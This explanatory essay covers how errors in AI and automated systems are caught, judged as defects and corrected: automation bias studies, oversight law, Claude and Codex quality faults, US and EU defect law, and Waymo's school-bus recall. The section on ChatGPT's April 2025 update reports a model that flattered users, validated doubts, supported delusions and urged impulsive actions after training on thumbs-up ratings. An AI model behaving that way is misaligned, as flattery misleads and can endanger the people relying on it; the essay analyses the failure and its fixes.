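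The number of errors found also depends on how much the reviewer checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model reviewed drafts of company financial figures and could look up a limited number of lines in the original accounts. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment used only 25 faulty drafts for each limit and is not direct evidence about people. But it suggests that a reviewer with time for only one lookup may miss most errors, even if the review looks like a safeguard.

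People can do even worse when software suggests an answer first, because they may accept its advice despite evidence against it. This is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for those with moderate experience and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the most experienced.

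These results show that expertise only partly protects against such mistakes. We can't infer from them how often radiologists make these mistakes in practice, because the experimenters invented the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong. Radiologists who work with a more accurate product would receive wrong suggestions less often, but they might also trust it more. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should, and argue that serious failures may be too rare to correct it.

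*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a larger simulated study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy below its normal level. The review adds that automation bias increases when an answer is harder to check, and that explanations from the software do not reliably help and sometimes make users trust a wrong answer more.

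Alert fatigue is the opposite problem, in which people dismiss correct warnings because they have seen so many false ones. In the earlier example of software with a low cut-off, the hospital received 95 correct warnings of cancer and 990 false alarms. A radiologist who responds to each warning will find nothing about ten times out of eleven, and may start to dismiss warnings more quickly. Price notes that an alert can be useful in one hospital and annoying in another, so a test in one hospital does not show whether the alert will be useful elsewhere. Engineers who receive hundreds of automated alarms about an AI system face the same problem.

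### A duty people may be unable to perform

Some laws rely on human oversight to catch errors. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that such laws require a person to be present but don't ensure that the person can do the job. If a hospital buys software because it detects patterns that doctors can't see, it makes little sense to ask a doctor to verify each one by eye. People also become less attentive when they watch a system that nearly always works. In Htin's view, a regulator that requires a task people can't reliably perform is effectively requiring a breach of duty.

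The overseer may then become what critics call a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system. Htin's main example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Even if the driver behaved badly, passive monitoring may not have been a sound safeguard.

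Htin proposes keeping human oversight but adding duties for the organisations that develop and use AI. An organisation that uses AI would have to train staff on how the system fails and design the work so that people stay active, for example by making a judge write down her reasoning before she sees a computer's risk score. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Both the developer and the organisation using the system would have to monitor it and report failures.

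This is better than just adding a person, but some of the proposed remedies are unproven. Htin wants software in high-stakes uses to highlight the data behind its answers, although the medical evidence suggests that explanations can fail to reduce automation bias. A company could meet that requirement without helping its staff catch more errors. The EU AI Act has a similar weakness. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and override the system, but people can know about the bias and still be affected by it. A more useful requirement would be to plant errors in the staff's normal work and measure how many they catch. If they catch only a quarter, their approval isn't strong evidence that an answer is right.

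### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

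OpenAI had trained the model by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers with high scores. For this update, the company added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

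The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these vague impressions. But the user trial was a poor check for sycophancy. It measured whether people liked the answers, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on the same thing, so flattery would improve the results of both.

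OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Recognising the problem had taken about three days, but OpenAI was still investigating the causes when it published its full account on 2 May.

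The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. That commitment addresses the decision that went wrong in April, and it could also apply to problems that a sycophancy test would miss because nobody has thought to measure them.

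### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that answers had gotten worse. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) later traced them to three faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Effect | Began | Main fix or reversal |
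|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long texts | Worse answers | 5 August | 4 September |
| A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious mistakes in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| New code for choosing words triggered a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for the Haiku 3.5 model, 12 September for Opus 3 |

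The routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so some people got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one misrouted message during this period.

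A small fault of this kind can look like noise. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of test questions right, and a misrouted request lowers that to 60%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by only 0.16 percentage points, and a test would need about 250,000 questions for that drop to reach twice its standard error. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by 3.2 points, and about 600 questions are enough. The test can detect either drop only if its questions go through the same servers as real requests.

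Anthropic gives several other reasons for the delay. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the tests did not detect them. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect the increase with that day's routine server change.

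The compiler fault was especially hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround that engineers had added for a related problem in December 2024 also hid the fault until August, when they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

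The routing fault had existed for 30 days when Anthropic deployed the fix. The company had opened its investigation only in late August. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident page, announced on 12 September that the company had identified the root causes. Anthropic then developed tests that better distinguished working software from broken software, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release and promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

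### Later complaints about coding agents

An investigation into rising complaints may find several small faults instead of one large one. After OpenAI launched a new model for Codex, its programming agent, in September 2025, more users said publicly that Codex had become worse, although the company's main measures didn't immediately show a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team linked feedback to the exact hardware that had handled each conversation and began sorting more than 100 reports a day. The team found several small problems, including slightly worse results on older hardware and a software fault that made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also became less accurate each time it replaced the earlier part of a conversation with a summary, and a growing share of sessions included such summaries.

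Another cluster of faults appeared in Claude Code and related products in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes. On 4 March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, then reversed this on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A programming mistake cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the mistake on 10 April. On 16 April, the company instructed the models to write shorter messages, but this made their code worse, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

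The complaints again looked like normal variation at first, because each change affected different users at different times. The memory fault had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only when it ran a broader set during the investigation.

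The continuous tests that Anthropic had promised in 2025 might not have caught these faults even if the tests had worked perfectly, because the 2026 changes were in the products built around the models. The service through which other companies use the models was unaffected. Anthropic's new measures focus on the products. More staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, every change to its standing instructions will go through a broad set of tests on each model, and changes that might reduce quality will reach users gradually.

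Meanwhile, users had gathered their own evidence. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude used to study code before changing it but had shifted to editing it straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but the company says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the faults.

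## When does the law treat repeated failures as a defect in the whole product?

If a product is defective, the manufacturer may have to warn every owner, repair every copy or pay for injuries, not just fix each bad outcome. American courts have most directly answered when a pattern of failures becomes a defect in cases about motor vehicles. A 1966 law requires vehicle manufacturers to notify owners of safety defects, and since 1974 they have also had to repair those defects for free. The law defines "defect" as including "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials", but doesn't specify how many failures make a defect.

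### The Wheels case

The first appeals court decision on the question was the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as the Wheels case. General Motors (GM) had fitted about 810,000 three-piece wheels to some 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years, and some of the wheels broke suddenly. In 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported an accident that injured someone, and the federal road-safety regulator, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to investigate. GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with large campers. In 1970 the regulator ordered GM to notify owners of a defect, GM refused, and the government sued.

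The government submitted statements from 160 owners who reported 436 broken wheels. A statistician estimated that the total would have been 1,503 if the government had contacted every owner known to have reported a failure. The trial judge ruled that a large number of failures was a defect, regardless of their cause. GM argued that only failures within the weight limits in the owner's manual should count.

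The D.C. Circuit rejected both definitions. The trial judge's definition would have covered even wheels that collapsed under four times their specified load and tyres that wore out with age. GM's definition ignored how people really use trucks, though one of its own lawyers had told the regulator that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion".

Instead, the court held that a vehicle or part is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse and poor maintenance that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but failures from ordinary ageing and wear don't count. The government doesn't have to explain why the part failed. For a part that should last as long as the vehicle, such as a wheel, it only has to show a significant number of failures. The manufacturer can then defend itself by proving that gross,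 unforeseeable abuse caused them. Some of the 160 owners had carried very heavy loads, so the court sent the case back for a trial on that defence without deciding whether the wheels were defective.

### How many failures are significant?

A "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial, and the court expected it would not normally be a large percentage of the parts made. The 436 reported failures were about 1 in 1,900 of the wheels, and the higher estimate was about 1 in 540. The court thought this evidence clearly showed a significant number, and GM had never denied it.

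The court listed three considerations: how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how important the part is to safe operation. In a bulletin on how it applies the law to automated safety technologies, NHTSA (2016) adds the severity of the harm. It cites the Wheels decision for all four, although the court didn't list severity.

This test differs from a control chart, which shows whether errors have risen above their usual level. Suppose one type of wheel has always failed at a rate of 1 in 1,900, while similar wheels fail at 1 in 100,000. Its chart would show nothing unusual, but the comparison would be strong evidence of a defect.

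Comparisons matter even more when an accident can happen without any fault in the product. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the government claimed in the US District Court for the District of Columbia that more than a million GM cars tended to lock their rear wheels too early when braking. The judge dismissed all the defect claims. He noted that wheels can lock even when the brakes work as intended, because the driver has braked too hard for the road conditions. A skid alone is therefore not evidence of a defective brake. Driverless cars raise the same difficulty because other drivers cause some of their crashes, so investigators need to know how often similar cars crash in similar traffic before they can conclude much from a crash count.

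### When investigators know the cause

The Wheels test lets a regulator act on many failures without knowing their cause. NHTSA's bulletin also states that if the cause of a hazard in software is known, "a defect exists regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures".

In the earlier example of the driverless car that kills a road worker, the regulator would have to wait for more deaths or find a comparable fleet with a better record as long as nobody could explain the death. Once engineers can reproduce the error, they can estimate how often it will happen again, and waiting for more deaths would add little to what they know.

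The legal support for acting before anything has failed is thinner than the bulletin suggests. NHTSA cites the Wheels decision, but the D.C. Circuit held there that failures can prove a defect even if their cause is unknown. That doesn't establish that a known cause is enough when nothing has failed. NHTSA also cites a 1977 decision about GM carburetors that could start engine fires, but the judges called the carburetor "admittedly defective", so they were deciding how dangerous it was. The better argument is that the law lists defects in construction, components and materials separately from defects in performance, so a badly built part can be defective before it fails. Software has no materials to inspect, but a flaw in its code or training seems close enough to a flaw in construction for the same reasoning to apply.

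NHTSA's bulletin still appears to be current. The agency's official list, *Guidance Documents*, included it in November 2025, and it was still on the Transportation Department's website in June 2026 with no notice of withdrawal. A new department rule, *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), took effect on 27 May 2026 and changed how the department's agencies issue guidance and bring enforcement cases. According to NBAA (2026), a business aviation association, guidance must now carry a disclaimer that it interprets the law and does not regulate. NHTSA's bulletin already states that it has no legal force, so a manufacturer could ask a court to reject the agency's view of software defects even while the bulletin remains current.

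### Why a defect must also be dangerous

A defect leads to a recall only if it creates an unreasonable risk to safety. A recall is a formal duty to remedy the defect in every affected product. If an update makes the radio in every car forget its stations, the number of failures is significant, but nobody is in danger. The Wheels judges didn't have to discuss this requirement at length, because a wheel that breaks on the road is plainly dangerous.

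Past failures prove a defect, but the risk concerns future harm. NHTSA says the defect must generally be likely to cause more than a negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths. If the hazard is serious enough, very few are needed. In the carburetor case, the court considered even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries unreasonable, and a manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that the number is falling. NHTSA treats some defects as safety defects however few injuries they are likely to cause, including those that start a fire or make the driver lose control.

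The word "unreasonable" also limits the duty. Congress chose it to allow a common-sense balance between safety and cost, and both the D.C. Circuit and NHTSA accept that manufacturers don't have to build products that never fail. Deciding how much risk is reasonable takes judgement, as did the hospital's choice of a cut-off for its scan reader. NHTSA considers how likely and how severe a hazard is, and gives its rarity less weight when the possible harm is grave.

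### European rules on compensation

The Court of Justice of the EU faced a similar question in *Boston Scientific* (2015), joined cases C-503/13 and C-504/13, although EU product liability law determines who pays for an injury, while the American recall law is meant to prevent one. A manufacturer had warned doctors that a seal in some of its pacemakers might degrade, drain the battery early and stop the device without warning. Surgeons replaced two patients' pacemakers, and nobody examined the old ones before they were destroyed. The patients' health insurer wanted the manufacturer to pay. The manufacturer replied that nobody had shown those two pacemakers were faulty.

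The Court ruled that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat any one of them as defective without proof that it has the fault. It relied on the abnormal risk and the very high level of safety that people with such implants are entitled to expect. The cost of replacement surgery also counted as damage if the surgery was needed to overcome the defect. One defibrillator had a switch that could stick, and the Court left the German courts to decide whether turning off the switch would have been enough.

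A newer law, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers products marketed earlier. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after its release, and any recall.

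Injured people often can't prove what went wrong inside a complex product. If proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. This resembles the approach in the Wheels case, where the government had to show that the wheels had failed and GM had to show that they had been abused.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. If faulty software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, she has lost only money, so she could not claim under the directive, even if the same fault had affected 3,000 people that week. The American law would not help her either, because it covers only vehicles and their equipment. She would have to appeal or rely on other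 laws, such as those on public administration or discrimination.

### Do the rules fit AI?

A model whose outputs vary from run to run may still be defective. The Wheels test didn't require most of GM's wheels to break, and most never did. A health chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose once in 100,000 answers could likewise be defective, even if it answers the same question correctly the next time. The *Boston Scientific* ruling may fit software better than pacemakers, because every copy of a model has the same chance of giving the dangerous answer, while only some of the pacemakers' seals might have degraded.

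But every language model has some chance of giving a dangerous answer, so if any potential error counted as a defect, all of them would be defective. The *Boston Scientific* ruling doesn't imply this, because the Court was concerned with an abnormal risk. A judge would therefore need to know what rate of dangerous answers is normal. Comparing a model only with its competitors could hide a defect, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If all of them overlook the same drug interaction, each will look normal beside the others. A judge should therefore also compare the model with a pharmacist or an ordinary dosing program.

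Frequent updates also make a safety record harder to interpret. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) points out that a record of miles driven without a crash becomes less reliable when the technology keeps changing. Suppose the health chatbot gives 50,000 answers a week and its developer releases a new version every Monday. Each version will give 0.5 dangerous answers on average, and about six versions in ten will give none. The developer could claim that no version had a significant number of failures, although the chatbot would give about 26 dangerous answers in a year.

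Courts should reject that argument unless an update changed the relevant behaviour. GM built the cars in the 1987 case with three combinations of rear brake linings and two kinds of valve, and the government still brought one case about all of them. Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer that controls a product's updates is liable for defects they introduce and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. In the US, NHTSA can exempt vehicles from its safety standards. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that fixed exemption conditions for the whole life of a driverless car are often impractical. The agency now sets conditions that it can change as the driving system develops.

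Normal operation is harder to define for a product that people can ask to do almost anything. One useful method, from the Wheels decision, is to look at what the manufacturer told its customers and how people used similar products. GM had fixed a plate to each truck giving a maximum total weight of 7,500 pounds, although the safe total with these wheels was only 5,500 to 6,700 pounds. A Chevrolet brochure showed a truck of the same series carrying a camper and towing a motorboat. The D.C. Circuit thought such facts could make heavy loads foreseeable, but it gave 12,000 pounds as an example of a load that nobody should have to expect.

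By the same reasoning, a company that advertises its chatbot for everyday health questions can't claim that asking it about paracetamol is misuse. Even a company that sells a writing assistant should expect medical questions if its logs contain thousands of them. A user who spends hours constructing a strange prompt to get a dangerous answer is more like the owner with the 12,000-pound load. But such a prompt can spread online in a day, and once thousands of people use it, the developer can no longer call that use unforeseeable.

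The Wheels judges also accepted that a part could be defective in police cars but not in family cars, because police drivers use it differently. Similarly, a model could be safe enough for drafting letters but defective in a product that advises nurses. This distinction helps when a company sells separate products. If it offers everyone the same chatbot, it would have to divide its records by type of use to show that a problem is confined to one type.

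### Would every software correction be a defect?

Developers can object that these rules would turn ordinary maintenance into a series of recalls. Every complex program has faults that its engineers know about, and good developers correct them routinely. If a known fault is a defect even before it causes a failure, each correction looks like an admission that the product was defective. Developers might then release fewer updates, describe them vaguely or avoid looking for causes. The worry is greatest for driverless cars, because almost any driving mistake could lead to a crash.

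Correcting software does not by itself prove that it was defective. Under the new EU directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better version, including an update, is available. In the United States, the risk must be unreasonable, and the regulator can exempt a defect that has no real consequence for safety. A change that makes a car brake more smoothly would not normally need a recall.

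When a correction addresses a rare but serious hazard, the best guide is how much harm to expect without the correction. Suppose 10,000 driverless cars each operate for 4,000 hours a year. If a fault makes the software miss a road worker once in a million hours, the fleet would miss about 40 a year. If a fault does so once in 10 billion hours, the fleet would miss one about every 250 years. The first fault is a strong candidate for a recall even if nobody has been hurt yet, and the second probably isn't. Such estimates can be badly wrong for rare events, so a developer should keep the evidence behind them.

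The calculation should not give the developer credit for correcting the error quickly. Otherwise a company could avoid reporting a defect by updating every car overnight, even though a recall of software such as Waymo's may require the same update. GM tried something similar with two letters it sent owners in 1969. The letters warned about overloading, and GM later argued that they met its duty to notify owners. The court disagreed, partly because the letters implied that the wheels had no defect. An update works better than a letter because it removes the danger even if the owner does nothing. But if the developer describes the update only as an improvement, people injured by the old version may never learn that the software was at fault.

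## How is an error corrected, and how is the fix shown to work?

A recall requires a manufacturer to fix a defect, but a software update may correct the wrong fault, or only one of several. Waymo's driverless taxis kept passing stopped school buses after the company had updated every car, so the case is a good example for examining how to judge a fix.

### Ways to correct an error

An organisation that finds an error has six main options. Suppose the benefits system has started to misread payslips from one payroll program.

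| Option | In the benefits system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the outcome | Pay the claimant what the agency owes her | The next claimant will get the same wrong answer |
| Roll back | Return to last month's version, which read these payslips correctly | Faults that the new version corrected will come back |
| Patch | Correct the code that reads these payslips | Engineers have to find the cause first |
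| Retrain | Train the model again with more of these payslips | Training is slow and can change answers on other payslips |
| Narrow the permitted uses | Send these payslips to staff | The agency has to know which cases go wrong |
| Suspend | Stop all automatic decisions | Every claimant has to wait, including those with simple claims |

Patching and retraining can remove a fault, but engineers usually have to understand it first. The agency can roll back, restrict or suspend the system within hours, so these options are useful while the cause is still unknown. OpenAI, for example, restored the old version of GPT-4o while it was still investigating why the new one flattered users. The agency also has to correct past outcomes, because fixing the system does not pay people whose claims it has already wrongly refused.

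### The correction cycle

Reliability engineers call the full process of correcting an error FRACAS, short for failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Someone reports an error, and investigators look for its root cause, the fault whose removal would stop the error from recurring. Engineers then make a change, test it, release it in stages and check whether the error returns.

Pan and colleagues apply this process to AI. They count retraining, revising a policy or tightening permissions as repairs, like replacing a part in a machine. They also want developers to document every change to a model, prompt or tool and retest whatever the change affects.

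Finding the root cause is often the hardest step, because investigators may stop at the first plausible fault. They can test their explanation by checking whether it fits all the errors. If some errors happened before the fault existed, or in copies of the system that never had it, those errors must have another cause.

To test a fix, engineers can rerun the failed cases on both the old and the new software. If the old software doesn't fail again, the test isn't reproducing the error. Engineers also need to rerun cases that used to succeed, in case the change has broken them.

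A staged release sends a fix to a few copies of the system first. This limits the damage if the fix is bad, but the other copies keep the known fault for longer. If a company updates its cars at a steady pace over 12 days, the cars drive with the fault for an average of six days after the fix is ready.

### One video from Atlanta

NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes a video that the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV aired in September 2025, showing a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on a swing-out arm, and drivers must wait while children get on or off. The car came from a side street and stopped at first, but then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and away past the stop arm.

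NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only one known incident, the one in the video. But Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July and were driving about two million more each week. Based on this mileage and its discussions with Waymo, the agency concluded that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

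The conclusion was right. The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District in Texas to review video from its buses' stop-arm cameras, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo. In a letter to the company dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Atlanta's public schools had recorded six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta*.

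One video had led to 25 known cases within about two months. That number depended on cameras, which Austin had on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. A district without cameras might have found none, even if Waymo's cars behaved the same way there.

### Waymo's explanation and the recall

Waymo explained the defect to the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path. The priority-vehicle rule and the change in prediction each had a sensible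 purpose, but together they caused the fault.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's own monitoring found that event. In October, its engineers identified the cause while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed school buses.

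On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to release the update before the next regular release. The company sent it out in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. It also includes other, unspecified improvements around school buses.

Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo on 24 November in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had developed a fix and would file a recall for it. Waymo decided on 2 December to issue a recall and filed the report on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems and put the share with the defect at "100%", meaning that all of them had run the faulty software, not that every car would pass every school bus.

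By then Waymo, which owned all the cars, had already updated them, so it had nothing left to install and no customers to notify. But the recall put the defect and its claimed remedy on the public record, and NHTSA could later check the remedy against the defect.

### Did the update correct the right fault?

Waymo's explanation is specific and plausible, but it fits a rise in violations after mid-September better than it fits all the known cases. Atlanta's count begins in May, three months before the release Waymo blames. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* places Austin's 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. A car that passed a bus in the first week of school was probably still running older software.

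According to the recall report, Waymo's engineers were studying "increased rates" of passing school buses, so there were presumably earlier cases. If a new fault adds to violations that already have other causes, correcting it will only bring the rate back to its old level.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The two school districts had counted 25 violations, so Waymo had not publicly attributed at least 13 of them to the fault. Some of those may have the same cause, because notices arrive by post and Waymo may not yet have classified them all. But any that happened before 20 August need another explanation.

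Five of Austin's 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo sent a letter saying, by the district's account, that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working". The dates don't support this. The last of the five violations happened by 14 November, and Waymo didn't finish updating its cars until 17 November, so all five cars may still have had the old software. The district still had good reason to complain about the letter, because Waymo sent it on the day the rollout began.

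Waymo could tell from its records whether the fix failed, the rollout was slow, or there was a second fault. NHTSA requested the relevant facts in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December: the exact software version in each car at the time of each incident, how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, what caused each incident, and when remote staff may let a car proceed past a bus.

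The violations after 17 November are harder to explain. One happened on 1 December, while students were boarding a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Waymo says every car had the new software by then. It filed its recall report on 10 December and did not include this case among the citations it linked to the fault.

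Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*, a news aggregator's summary, lists more violations on 11, 12 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought Austin's total to 24.

### The case of 12 January 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the best public account of a violation after the update, though the account is preliminary. The board is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents.

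At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, and then a remote worker in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

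Here the software stopped, stayed still while others drove past, and asked for help, as the November update was meant to ensure. The failure came from the remote worker, who was supposed to catch errors but gave a wrong answer that released the car when it was right to wait. Changing how the software ranks its priorities would not prevent this unless the change also limited what the remote worker could authorise.

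The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The worker may have made a slip, which is little evidence that other workers would make the same mistake. But if the video was unclear, the training poor or the question easy to misread, other workers will give the same wrong answer. Waymo could require a second person to confirm any "No" when the car's own cameras detect flashing lights. Cars would then wait longer whenever the software mistook a delivery truck for a school bus, but that delay seems minor compared with the possible harm to a child.

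The case also shows why a count of violations can't identify a cause. A camera on the bus records a car stopping and then passing the bus, whether the car drove on because its software classified it as in the way or because a worker said it could.

### How long a clean record has to be

Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week gives a way to judge the evidence for any fix. Under the Poisson model, the probability of t weeks with no violations is

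P(none) = e^(−1.5 × t)

if nothing has improved and Waymo's cars meet as many school buses as before. For two weeks, this is e^(−3), or about 5%. A fortnight without a violation is therefore decent evidence of some improvement, but it doesn't show how much. If the fix had removed half of the violations, two clean weeks would occur 22% of the time. If it had removed nine in ten, they would occur 74% of the time.

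Austin had such a gap, with no known violation for the 16 days between 14 November and 1 December. But the buses didn't run during the Thanksgiving holiday, so the real exposure was much shorter than two weeks. Late discovery can also make a recent period look better than it was. Between 18 and 20 November, the district learned of three more violations, all at least four days old.

The rest of the term was no more conclusive. At the old rate, Austin would have had about seven violations from 18 November to 19 December, and it had four. Even with no improvement, the probability of four or fewer was about 19%, and it is higher if we leave out the holiday. We would also expect about four if the update had removed only the blamed fault. If that fault caused 12 of the 25 known cases, correcting it completely would reduce Austin's rate from 1.5 violations a week to about 0.8, or between three and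 four over the period.

By the rule of three, it takes 20 weeks without a violation to show that the rate has fallen by at least 90%, to 0.15 a week or less. Showing that it is below one violation per school year would take about three school years without one, and no period without violations is long enough to show that the rate is zero.

Waymo could collect evidence faster by counting encounters with school buses across the country. Its safety chief said in January that its cars handle "thousands" of these encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). If there are 3,000 a week, ten weeks without a violation would show a rate below 1 in 10,000. The count would have to include buses that the software failed to recognise, because otherwise the worst errors would be missing from both the violations and the total. Waymo would need an outside record, such as bus-camera video, to find those errors.

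### The regulator's query into the remedy

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo had completed the update. The agency will try to find out why. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

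The fact that most incidents came after the update is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the period after the update was much longer. About 13 school weeks passed between the start of the 2025 school year and the update, and roughly 35 between the update and the query. If NHTSA counted from the start of that school year and the cars met equally many buses each week, an unchanged rate would put 73% of incidents after the update. Even if the update had cut the rate by 60%, more than half would still have come after it.

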